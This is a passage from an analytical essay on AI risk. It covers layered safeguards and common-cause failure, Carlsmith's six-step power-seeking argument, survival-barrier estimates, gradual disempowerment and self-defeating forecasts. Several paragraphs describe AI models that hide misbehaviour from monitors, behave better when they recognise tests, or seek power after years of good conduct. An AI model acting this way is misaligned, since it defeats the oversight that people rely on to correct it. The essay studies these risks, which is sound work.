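But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have not done nearly enough of this. They call the policy response so far "underwhelming" and blame it partly on how many agencies and lawmakers have to agree. They also concede that the balance was "completely upset" for a time in the early internet, when teenagers could take major websites offline, and that government action might have reduced the harm.

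Organisations spend too little on resilience partly because its benefits are spread so widely, a point that *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) repeats from the *International AI Safety Report*. A school that secures its network also protects the families and suppliers who exchange messages with it, but the school pays the whole cost. Simons and colleagues also warn that companies can use talk of resilience to pass responsibility to the people who have to adjust to their products.

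This admission weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case more than they allow. A government deciding whether to delay a dangerous model has to consider the defences that exist, which may be much weaker than the ones it could have built. If most hospitals still have 71% of their weaknesses unfixed when an open model arrives, a further delay has some value even though it can't last. Delay matters most for hazards where a single successful attack could do irreversible damage.

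Thompson's position has the opposite weakness, because a delay reduces harm permanently only if defenders use it. Project Glasswing shows that checking and repair can take up much of that time. If defenders did nothing during a five-month delay, attackers would find the same vulnerabilities when it ended, with a model that was probably cheaper to run.

The two sides disagree less about what to do than their exchange suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They call Glasswing important but insufficient. Glasswing combined the two approaches, since Anthropic restricted a model to help others prepare for similar ones. Most of its first partners could afford to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same help for schools and hospitals, which would need public money to hire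 people who can make the repairs.

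## How the mechanisms combine, weaken and fail together

Project Glasswing put two obstacles in an attacker's way by limiting access to the model and repairing software. Engineers call such a combination *defence in depth*. They also call it the Swiss cheese model, because something can pass through a stack of slices only where the holes in every slice line up. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applied the idea to general-purpose AI and advised against relying on any single line of defence, because the systems change quickly and are hard to understand.

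### The arithmetic of layers

A company might protect a chatbot with three safeguards: the model's refusals, software that checks its answers, and staff who review suspicious accounts. If each misses 10% of threats and their failures are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. Independence means that a threat that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

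A *common-cause failure* is one event or weakness that disables several safeguards at once. Let c be its probability, q the share of threats that each safeguard otherwise misses, and n the number of safeguards:

*Share of threats that get through = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ*

If c is 2%, the three safeguards together miss about 2.1% of threats, which is 21 times as many as before. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared failure, so adding a fourth safeguard hardly helps.

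| Situation | Share of threats that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| The same, with a 2% chance of a shared failure | 2.1% |
| A fourth safeguard added | 2.01% |
| Three safeguards, each missing 5% instead of 10% | 2.01% |
| Three safeguards missing 10%, with the shared failure cut to 1% | 1.1% |

Two situations can produce the 2.1%. If the shared failure occurs separately on each attempt, about 21 attempts in 1,000 succeed and the defender soon notices. The shared failure may instead be a permanent flaw that has a 2% chance of existing. There is then a 98% chance that the flaw is absent and about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and a 2% chance that it exists and every attempt succeeds once attackers find it. A good record is weak evidence that there is no such flaw, because the flaw does no damage until somebody finds it.

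Safeguards can also fail together even when nothing has disabled them, if the same threats are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each misses 1% of the 90% of threats that are easy to catch and 91% of the 10% that are hard. Each safeguard then misses 10% of threats overall. If their misses are independent within each group, all three miss the same threat about 7.5% of the time. A company that tested them separately and multiplied the results would expect a combined miss rate of 0.1%, which is about 75 times too low.

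In Anthropic's test of human approval, the automated classifier and the human testers together let 10.4% of the dangerous commands past, only slightly more than the roughly 9.5% expected if their failures had been independent.

### Shared causes of failure

The most obvious shared weakness arises when a company uses the same AI model to do a task and to check it. The model may then tend to overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Using models from two developers should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The problem is worse if the model is misaligned, because the monitor may have the same reason to hide the misbehaviour as the system it monitors. Similarly, in EleutherAI's model of oversight, uncooperative AI labour creates gaps in the monitoring of other AI labour.

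Several safeguards may also rely on the same evidence. A developer uses test results to decide whether to release a model, what the model may do and how closely to watch it. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them than it would in deployment, all three decisions will be too lenient.

Organisations that seem independent often depend on the same suppliers. Two hospitals may have separate security teams but run the same software, so a single flaw can expose both, as the flaw in Brotli exposed many websites. If both also buy their monitoring from one company, a fault there could stop both from noticing an attack.

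Competition can weaken every safeguard inside a company at once. A developer afraid of falling behind may shorten its tests, hire fewer reviewers and postpone security repairs. If this raises the share of threats that each of three safeguards misses from 10% to 20%, the share that all three miss rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%, even if their failures remain independent. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues represents all such precautions with a single safety level, but in practice some are easy to cut because nobody outside the company can require them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI, but note that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

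Safeguards run by different organisations are less likely to fail for the same reason. Hugging Face's security staff contained the July 2026 attack even though several of OpenAI's safeguards were missing or had failed. DNA screening could still work if an AI developer's tests, filters and monitoring all failed.

### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

Some researchers have used the same kind of multiplication to estimate the chance of the worst outcomes. Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

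| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
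| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses *existential catastrophe* to mean roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes in the premises' probabilities can produce a revision of that size. Raising the first five by no more than 11 percentage points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, gives an overall probability of 10%. Carlsmith calls his estimate highly unstable and says his main aim is to set out the argument so that people can debate its parts.

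Correction matters most at the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument. His figures imply a 60% chance that people would avoid permanent disempowerment even after AI systems had sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. If that chance were 80%, his final estimate would halve.

He gives several reasons to expect correction to work. A system that wanted power would need computing power, money and perhaps human help, and would have to get them without being noticed. A frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or an international agreement. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, probably by too much.

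Correction could also fail. If AI capabilities rise very quickly, people will have little time to learn from early failures. If safe systems cost more or do less than unsafe ones, careful organisations will be at a disadvantage, including those trying to defend everyone else. And a system with long-term aims may behave well for years after its release, then seek power when a crisis makes people less able to stop it.

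### Four barriers that could save humanity

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. They ask what could prevent AI from destroying humanity, and they describe four barriers:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
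- *Oversight*: some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity survives if any one of these four mechanisms works, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 50% × 50% × 50% × 50%, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues use several sets of figures to show how much the answer varies.

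| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper states that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that figure is how many times as likely the pessimist thinks destruction is. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, a ratio of about three.

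Cappelen and colleagues raise objections to each barrier. A technical plateau is hard to reconcile with AI's recent progress and the money and talent going into it. Even if progress stopped at human level, millions of AI systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be enough to threaten humanity. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country and company could gain by breaking it. Alignment may fail because AI systems and people compete for scarce resources and for control. An AI system that ignored people would not solve the problem, because developers would keep building new ones until they had one that was useful.

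Oversight depends on parts that can fail, such as human supervisors and shutdown switches, and Cappelen and colleagues want it to last for thousands of years. A yearly risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about 26% over 3,000 years. If improving safeguards steadily halved the yearly risk every century, the total would be about 1.4%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so steadily, because each new capability could bring a dangerous period before safeguards caught up.

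They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of preventing extremely powerful AI still has to give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of working to bring the risk down to 5%. This is a useful challenge to anyone who is confident of survival but has never asked what would bring it about. But the long period makes it easier to doubt every barrier, so the 5% shouldn't be read as an estimate for the next few decades.

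### Are long chains biased?

A common objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is that splitting an event into many steps makes it look too unlikely. People may hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, and the effect compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. If the right figure for each of six steps is 90%, the event has a 53% chance. Someone who cautiously gives each step 70% will get 12%.

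In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won. This doesn't prove the method was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But a candidate who had survived five stages would be much stronger than he had seemed at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth should have been well above 50%.

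Carlsmith's figures are less open to this criticism because he makes each one conditional on the earlier premises, and he puts two of them at 80% or more. It is still easy to condition incorrectly. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, they are probably more capable than one would have guessed beforehand, and people are probably worse at controlling them. The 40% he assigns to the fifth premise has to reflect both.

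Splitting an event into steps is also useful because a vivid story, such as one about a robot uprising, can seem likely until someone lists everything that has to go wrong. A sensible precaution is to estimate the whole event directly as well, and to look for the cause if the two estimates differ greatly.

*AI Survival Stories* is open to the same objection, since it also multiplies several probabilities to get the chance of destruction. Adding a fifth barrier with a 50% chance of success would cut the risk from 6.25% to about 3%. Its barriers may also be less independent than they look. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to them as structurally independent, but later concede that a conflict between AI and people would make both alignment and oversight harder. If oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the other figures stay at 50%, the risk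 rises to 9.4%. Their formula can account for this if the user lowers the estimate for oversight.

### Routes and barriers left out

Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that each method can also miss some scenarios. Carlsmith's chain covers only one route to catastrophe, not others such as deliberate misuse, so it gives a lower bound on the probability. *AI Survival Stories* may leave out routes to survival, so it gives an upper bound. Dung recommends using both to find a range, and treating it as a sign of error if the lower bound is above the upper one.

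Dung's example of a missing route to survival is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. He compares this to the fact that no single person has been able to destroy humanity so far. Many of these systems might have goals that conflict with human ones, and people might not be able to switch them off, so the example does not fit the description of oversight very well. One could add a barrier called "everything else", but he points out that nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

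In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you have probably covered most of the reasons he might stay away. The comparison makes their method look a little better than it is, because people have been to many parties but have never lived with extremely powerful AI.

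They are willing to count a world with many AI systems as a fifth route to survival, and offer a simple model of why it might be safer. Suppose each system has a 50% chance of being aligned. With one system, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. With many, about half will be aligned, and if the two halves bargain instead of fighting, humanity survives with about half the resources. But the systems might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, or alignment might weaken a system and so reduce its bargaining power.

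Dung's bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are about right. Someone who is too pessimistic about every step in Carlsmith's chain will get a "lower bound" that is too high. The two published calculations also measure different things. Carlsmith covers the period to 2070 and one kind of AI behaviour, while *AI Survival Stories* covers thousands of years and includes misuse by terrorists. The similarity between his 5% and the paper's 6.25% is a coincidence, and the true risk does not have to lie between them.

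### How a safeguard can raise risk

Both calculations treat a safeguard as either working or failing, but it can also change how people behave. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers felt better protected and took more risks, and the extra deaths among pedestrians cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. Taking more risk in response to better protection is known as *risk compensation*.

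Later evidence suggests that the effect is usually too small to cancel the benefit. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on seat-belt use from across the United States and found that wearing seat belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government's road-safety agency had estimated. It found no significant evidence that wearing them made drivers careless. Full compensation also seems unlikely because, if a seat belt halves the chance of dying in a crash, crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit to drivers. But a driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so even a small increase in crashes would harm them.

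AI leaves more room for risk compensation than driving does. A driver can spend only so many hours on the road, but a company that trusts its AI agents can run many times more of them. If a new check stops 80% of harmful actions, a fivefold increase in actions cancels the benefit. Users of Claude Code gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, although that may be a reasonable response to good results. The people who decide to take the extra risk are also often not the ones who would be harmed, as when a driver's risk-taking endangers pedestrians.

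*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a version of this problem called the "dangerous valley". A developer won't release a system that is very likely to cause a disaster, because the disaster would hurt the developer too. If researchers make the system somewhat safer, releasing it may become worthwhile for the developer even though the risks to everyone else still outweigh the benefits.

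For example, suppose that release would earn a developer $1 billion and benefit nobody else, and that a disaster would cost $100 billion, of which the developer would bear a tenth.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Released? | Expected net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | No | $0 |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | Yes | −$4 billion |
| 0.5% | $0.05 billion | Yes | +$0.5 billion |

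Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% makes society worse off, but cutting it to 0.5% makes society better off than if nobody had worked on safety. The problem goes away if the developer has to bear the whole loss, or if a regulator can block the release. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest licensing, along with better security to stop reckless groups from stealing a system and releasing it. They expect such measures can largely avoid the problem, and they still think alignment research is extremely valuable.

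Developers can also enter the valley by mistake. If they overestimate how well a safeguard works, they may release a system they would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues call this a false sense of security and worry that it could affect whole societies. Methods that make today's chatbots polite may not control much more capable systems, but a few years without obvious failures could persuade governments that the problem is solved. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's release of a visibly misaligned Bing chatbot in 2023 may even have been good for the world, because it drew attention to the problem without doing much harm.

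Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safeguard stops an AI system that could destroy a small city. Since there is no disaster, nobody bans more powerful AI, and ten years later a system that can bypass the safeguard destroys humanity. They conclude that safety researchers should put some effort into "accident leveraging", preparing to use an accident or a near miss to win support for a ban. In their reply, they stress that they don't support causing accidents or allowing them to happen.

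The imagined case shows that preventing an accident can have a hidden downside, but it is weak evidence that the downside is usually large. Preventing the accident has a certain benefit, whereas the accident might never have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues themselves point out that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet governments have not banned cars or all polluting machines. They also expect people to blame an AI accident on human error, or on one faulty feature that the developer can remove. Publicising near misses therefore makes more sense than letting accidents happen, because near misses can teach some of the same lessons without the deaths.

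### Gradual disempowerment

Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that seek power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without such AI systems. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises this danger as a slow loss of human control over the large systems that people depend on, such as politics, the economy and culture.

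Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and enough public consent to avoid strikes and revolts. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, each company and government has a reason to replace people, and each replacement reduces people's ability to object. For example, a strike puts little pressure on an employer when the strikers do only 5% of the work.

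Economic, political and cultural changes caused by AI can reinforce one another. Companies that need few workers may become rich enough to influence laws in their favour. A government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters, and AI-produced media may make the new arrangements seem normal. People may be unable to reverse these changes by the time they want to, even if no individual decision was malicious or unwise for the person who made it.

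If institutions stopped needing human cooperation, many countervailing mechanisms would weaken together in a common-cause failure. Customers who leave an unsafe company, employees who report its misconduct, juries that award damages and voters who demand regulation all rely on institutions that respond to people.

One objection is that people could have power without working, because they would still own property and shares and could still vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments pay them pensions and compete for their support. But retired people live in societies that depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire themselves. Property and votes also give people power only to the extent that courts, police and officials respect them. Countries that live on oil revenue are an imperfect precedent for governments that don't need their citizens' labour. Many are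 authoritarian, but Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained a democracy. This suggests that such institutions can survive the change if they are in place beforehand, although Norway still needs its citizens to run them.

Others doubt that the process would get very far if AI systems did what their owners wanted. People could ask their AI advisers whether they were losing influence, and then use those advisers to organise against it. This would help people who hadn't noticed the problem, but it wouldn't necessarily relieve competitive pressure. A factory owner may understand that replacing workers weakens everyone's bargaining position, and still do it because her rivals will. Countries have reached agreements about shared problems such as pollution, but often slowly.

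The argument also assumes that AI will replace human labour almost completely. If people remain better or cheaper at some important work, or if customers prefer dealing with them, institutions will still need them. There is little sign of broad replacement so far, and Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment. This is weak evidence about much more capable systems, but it means the case for gradual disempowerment rests mainly on theory and historical comparison.

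Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, explains why governments might not correct a risk even when its gradual build-up should give them time. A precautionary rule tells governments to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, but each year of AI development may add too little danger to trigger the rule. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a careful government, when judging a year's risk, would also count how that year's development makes society more dependent on AI and a later ban harder. They agree that this is difficult in practice, because nobody can say exactly when the danger has passed the limit and because one country's ban would not stop the others.

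Gradual disempowerment could also fall outside both of the earlier calculations. Carlsmith counts only cases where people lose power because AI systems seek it. Cappelen and colleagues include a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but not one in which AI systems hold political control and leave people much of their personal freedom. Whether the second future is a catastrophe depends partly on what people value. Anyone who considers it one should add its probability to either estimate.

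## Predictions that change what they predict

Carlsmith's estimate depends partly on how people would respond after power-seeking AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. Their response could depend on the forecasts they had read. People may prevent a disaster because it was forecast, but they may relax if the forecast is that they will prevent it.

Suppose a flaw in hospital software has a 20% chance of causing a serious outage next year if nobody repairs it, and a 1% chance if hospitals install a repair. A *warning* describes what will happen if nobody acts, so it uses the 20% figure. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability under a stated assumption, such as 1% if hospitals install the repair. An *all-things-considered forecast* accounts for how people are likely to respond. If there is a 70% chance that hospitals will install the repair, this forecast is 70% × 1% + 30%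 × 20%, or 6.7%. Two experts who gave figures of 20% and 6.7% might seem to disagree about the software even if they agreed on every number in this calculation.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on forecasting, suggests that estimates of AI risk vary widely partly because some people assume that companies will invest heavily in safety or that governments will regulate strictly, and others don't. People often don't say which they have assumed. Expert surveys of AI risk can have the same ambiguity.

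### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster. He calls this *sleepwalk bias* because the forecaster imagines people sleepwalking into trouble. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution and predictions that the world would run out of resources.

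He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. The second is that people confuse warnings with predictions, sometimes for a good reason. Everyone knows that somebody will act, so a warning about what would happen if nobody did may have little effect. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, so it may do more to prevent the disaster.

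Schubert expects inaction to be more likely when a disaster comes too fast for people to react, or when they can't tell whether it is coming, as before the 2008 financial crisis. People may also see it coming but care more about immediate concerns, as with climate change. Conflict may stop them from cooperating, or each may leave the work to others. The problem may also be technically harder than they first thought. Schubert guesses that forecasters don't adjust their predictions enough to the circumstances, so they sometimes expect too little inaction, though more often too much.

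On this account, forecasts of frequent, visible harms from AI are more likely to be too gloomy than forecasts of gradual disempowerment, where each step may look harmless and competitors have trouble stopping together. Schubert himself mentions advanced AI as a possible example of a disaster people can't clearly see coming.

He also calls the bias one consideration that others could outweigh. People who study existential risk may have the bias, but they have thought about the subject a great deal and may have overcome it or even overcorrected. He adds that it would be dangerous to use the idea as a reason to do less about such risks.

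Readers of Schubert's post replied with cases in which people had time to act and failed. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet its crew did not fill the lifeboats. Schubert answered that his claim was about averages. A case counts against it only if people expected a response that never came, and there must be enough such cases to outweigh those in which a response came that people had not expected.

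Another commenter pointed out that nobody had collected a representative sample of predictions. Forecasters will look too pessimistic in a list of disasters that people avoided and too optimistic in a list of disasters that happened. Some of the famous examples may not be failed predictions. One commenter argued that Malthus predicted famine only if population grew without limit, which it did not. The bias is plausible, but these lists can't show how common or large it is.

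### When a public forecast can be accurate

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 50% if the public expects no danger, and falls as the announced risk, p, rises:

*True risk = 0.5 × (1 − p)*

Suppose that announcing a risk of p changes the true risk to 0.5 − 0.5p. A forecaster who announces 50% lowers the true risk to 25%. If she corrects her announcement to 25%, people relax a little and the true risk rises to 37.5%. Her announcement stays accurate only if p = 0.5 − 0.5p, which gives p = 1/3, or about 33%.

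If hospitals install the software repair only when the announced risk is at least 10%, no announcement can be accurate. Announcing a risk of 10% or more leads hospitals to install the repair, which makes the true risk 1%. Announcing a lower risk leaves the software unrepaired, with a true risk of 20%.

| Announced risk | True risk if concern grows gradually | True risk if hospitals act only at 10% or more |
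|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 20% |
| 9% | 45.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 45% | 1% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 1% |

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections the same year, showed that an accurate public forecast can exist if the outcome responds *continuously* to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

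Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing in *Performative Prediction* (2023). The drawing is a square with the announced risk along the bottom and the true risk up the side, both from 0% to 100%. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A line showing the true risk for each announced risk must start on or above the diagonal at 0% and end on or below it at 100%, so it has to touch the diagonal somewhere unless it has a gap. In the hospital example it has a gap, because the true risk drops from 20% to 1% at exactly the point where the line would have crossed the diagonal.

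Real responses may be more gradual. If no hospital acts at 5%, all of them act at 15%, and the share acting rises steadily in between, an announcement of about 10.2% is accurate. A commenter on the forecasting essay objects to calling such cases paradoxes for this reason. He thinks a smooth response is much more typical of questions such as how far the climate will warm.

Even when an accurate announcement exists, a forecaster may not find it. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani recall that people once thought the problem hopeless because each correction would provoke a new reaction, without end. In the first example, repeated corrections do settle at one third. But if the true risk were 0.8 − 2p, and never below zero, a forecaster who began at 30% would correct to 20%, then 40%, then 0%, then 80%, and then alternate between 0% and 80% forever. To find the accurate answer,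 about 27%, she would have to solve the equation, which requires knowing how people will react. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in some well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster may also prefer an inaccurate announcement. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this can happen under any of the standard scoring rules that normally reward honesty. One common rule penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. If announcing a risk of p makes the true risk 0.5 × (1 − p), the accurate announcement is one third, which gives an average penalty of 0.222. Announcing 37.5% lowers the true risk to about 31% and the average penalty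 to 0.219. Exaggerating slightly improves the forecaster's score because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

### Private and conditional forecasts

A private forecast avoids the difficulty because it doesn't affect the outcome. If the hospitals have already heard a warning of a 20% risk and are installing the repair, an insurer can privately forecast a 1% risk and be right. But the insurer has to keep the forecast from anyone who might act on it, so it can't be used to persuade people to prevent the disaster.

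A pair of conditional forecasts can be made public, because "20% without the repair and 1% with it" remains true whichever option the hospitals choose. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of Covid-19, where a forecast of many infections may lead people to practise social distancing and so prevent those infections. They recommend forecasting infections both with and without distancing, much as climate scientists forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution.

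This works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the response it names. If the warning also led hospitals to postpone operations, an outage would do less damage even without the repair, and a forecast of that damage could be wrong. The response and the outcome also must not share a hidden cause. For example, well-run hospitals might install the repair first and have fewer outages even without it. A stronger warning would then persuade badly run hospitals to install it too, so the outage rate among hospitals with the repair would rise.

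*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can be right on average, even when the response to a forecast changes abruptly, by choosing among forecasts at random. Suppose a forecaster covers many flaws like the one in the hospital software. She announces a 10% risk for ten in every 19, chosen at random, and 9.9% for the other nine. The true risk is 1% for the first ten and 20% for the other nine, which averages 10%, almost exactly what she announced. But every individual forecast is badly wrong, and a hospital that reads one learns almost nothing about its own risk. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also needs many similar events, so it offers little help with a catastrophe that could happen only once.

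Conditional forecasts have a weakness too. People either act or they don't, so they can check only one of the two forecasts. If the hospitals install the repair and nothing happens, nobody observes what would have happened without it.

### The year-2000 problem

Early programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so many computers could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that this fault, known as Y2K, would disrupt power stations, banks and aircraft. Organisations spent as much as $500 billion on repairs and checks, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

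John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's Y2K preparations, said in an interview that the quiet night showed the repairs had worked, not that the problem had been minor (USINFO, 2000). Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted and that organisations should have repaired only their most critical systems in advance and the rest when they failed.

Both accounts predict a quiet night, so observing one does little to decide between them. Suppose someone starts out thinking the danger was equally likely to have been serious or minor. These odds and the other figures below are invented.

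| What happened | Chance if the danger was serious | Chance if it was minor | New probability that it was serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trouble in a country that made repairs | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| No trouble in a country that made none | 10% | 99% | 9% |
| No trouble in a country with an even chance of having made repairs unnoticed | 50% | 99% | 34% |

An unprepared country is therefore much better evidence than a prepared one, but only if it really was unprepared. The argument over Italy shows how hard that is to establish. Quiggin notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, that work there covered only critical systems, and that the country had no serious trouble. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports, however, that when the Italian coordinator checked with important utilities, they told him the problem had "been fixed". Multinational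 companies that depended on those utilities had apparently worked with them without anyone telling the government.

Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports that American analysts relied on information about other countries that was often scarce, vague or arbitrary. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, suggested that they had wrongly assumed the rest of the world worked like American business. This is close to sleepwalk bias, since they may have missed much of what other countries did in response.

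Umpleby adds that late starters saved time because early ones published lists of the equipment that needed repair. Quiggin doubts this because, according to the warnings, somebody had to check huge numbers of individual devices. Both could be partly right. If the early work revealed that few devices were vulnerable, later countries had much less to do, but the original warnings had exaggerated the danger.

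Russia had another advantage because engineers at some of its power stations had replaced faulty automatic controls with manual operation. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) likewise partly attributes the lack of trouble in Russia and eastern Europe to their lower dependence on technology and their experience of coping with failures. Quiggin accepts that low dependence could explain the result in very poor countries but calls that explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere.

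Looking at small American businesses and schools avoids some of the difficulties of comparing countries. Many made few preparations, and Quiggin reports that they had few problems. This is good evidence that much of the checking in similar organisations was unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about hospitals or air traffic systems, where a failure may do damage before anyone can repair it. A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's later retrospective, *Y2K*, had found faults that would have affected a large medical laboratory company. He pointed out that samples spoil and some tests are urgent. Quiggin agreed that repairs to such critical systems were worthwhile.

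Comparisons also depend on honest reporting. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Bob Bennett says that many people overseas were too embarrassed to admit their problems. American firms kept quiet too. Over 70% told surveys before the new year that they had already had Y2K faults, but the public had heard about almost none of them.

Quiggin's evidence was better than hindsight because he predicted the result. One consultancy expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. No failures of critical systems had been reported in 1999, so he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. The evidence supports a low estimate, but zero is too confident, because even if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been one, there would have been about a 37% chance of seeing none.

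A fair comparison would need similar organisations with the same software, independent checks of what each had repaired, and equally complete reports of failures. Quiggin says almost nobody did serious peer-reviewed research on the question. Most likely, repairs prevented real trouble in some large systems, and people also spent a great deal on systems that hardly needed attention. Y2K is therefore a mixed example of sleepwalk bias, because to the extent that the danger was small, forecasters overestimated the hazard rather than underestimating the response.

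The people who gave the warnings also had little reason to tone them down. Quiggin points out that anyone who recommended doing less would be blamed for any failure, while anyone who recommended full repairs could credit the repairs with any success. Umpleby describes the manager of a large British project who expected small effects but didn't tell his worried superiors, because he needed their commitment to get changes made.

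### When reassurance weakens the response

Suppose a forecaster expects hospitals to repair their software and therefore announces a risk of 1%. If hospitals act only on forecasts of at least 10%, they will leave the software unrepaired, and the risk will be 20%. The forecast would have been correct if she had not announced it. Schubert makes the general point that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves, just as pessimistic ones can.

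*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory seems certain, so a more extreme forecast pulls the true chance of victory closer to 50%. Under the paper's formula, if a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, publishing that forecast lowers the chance to about 64%. The formula is an illustration and does not come from voting data.

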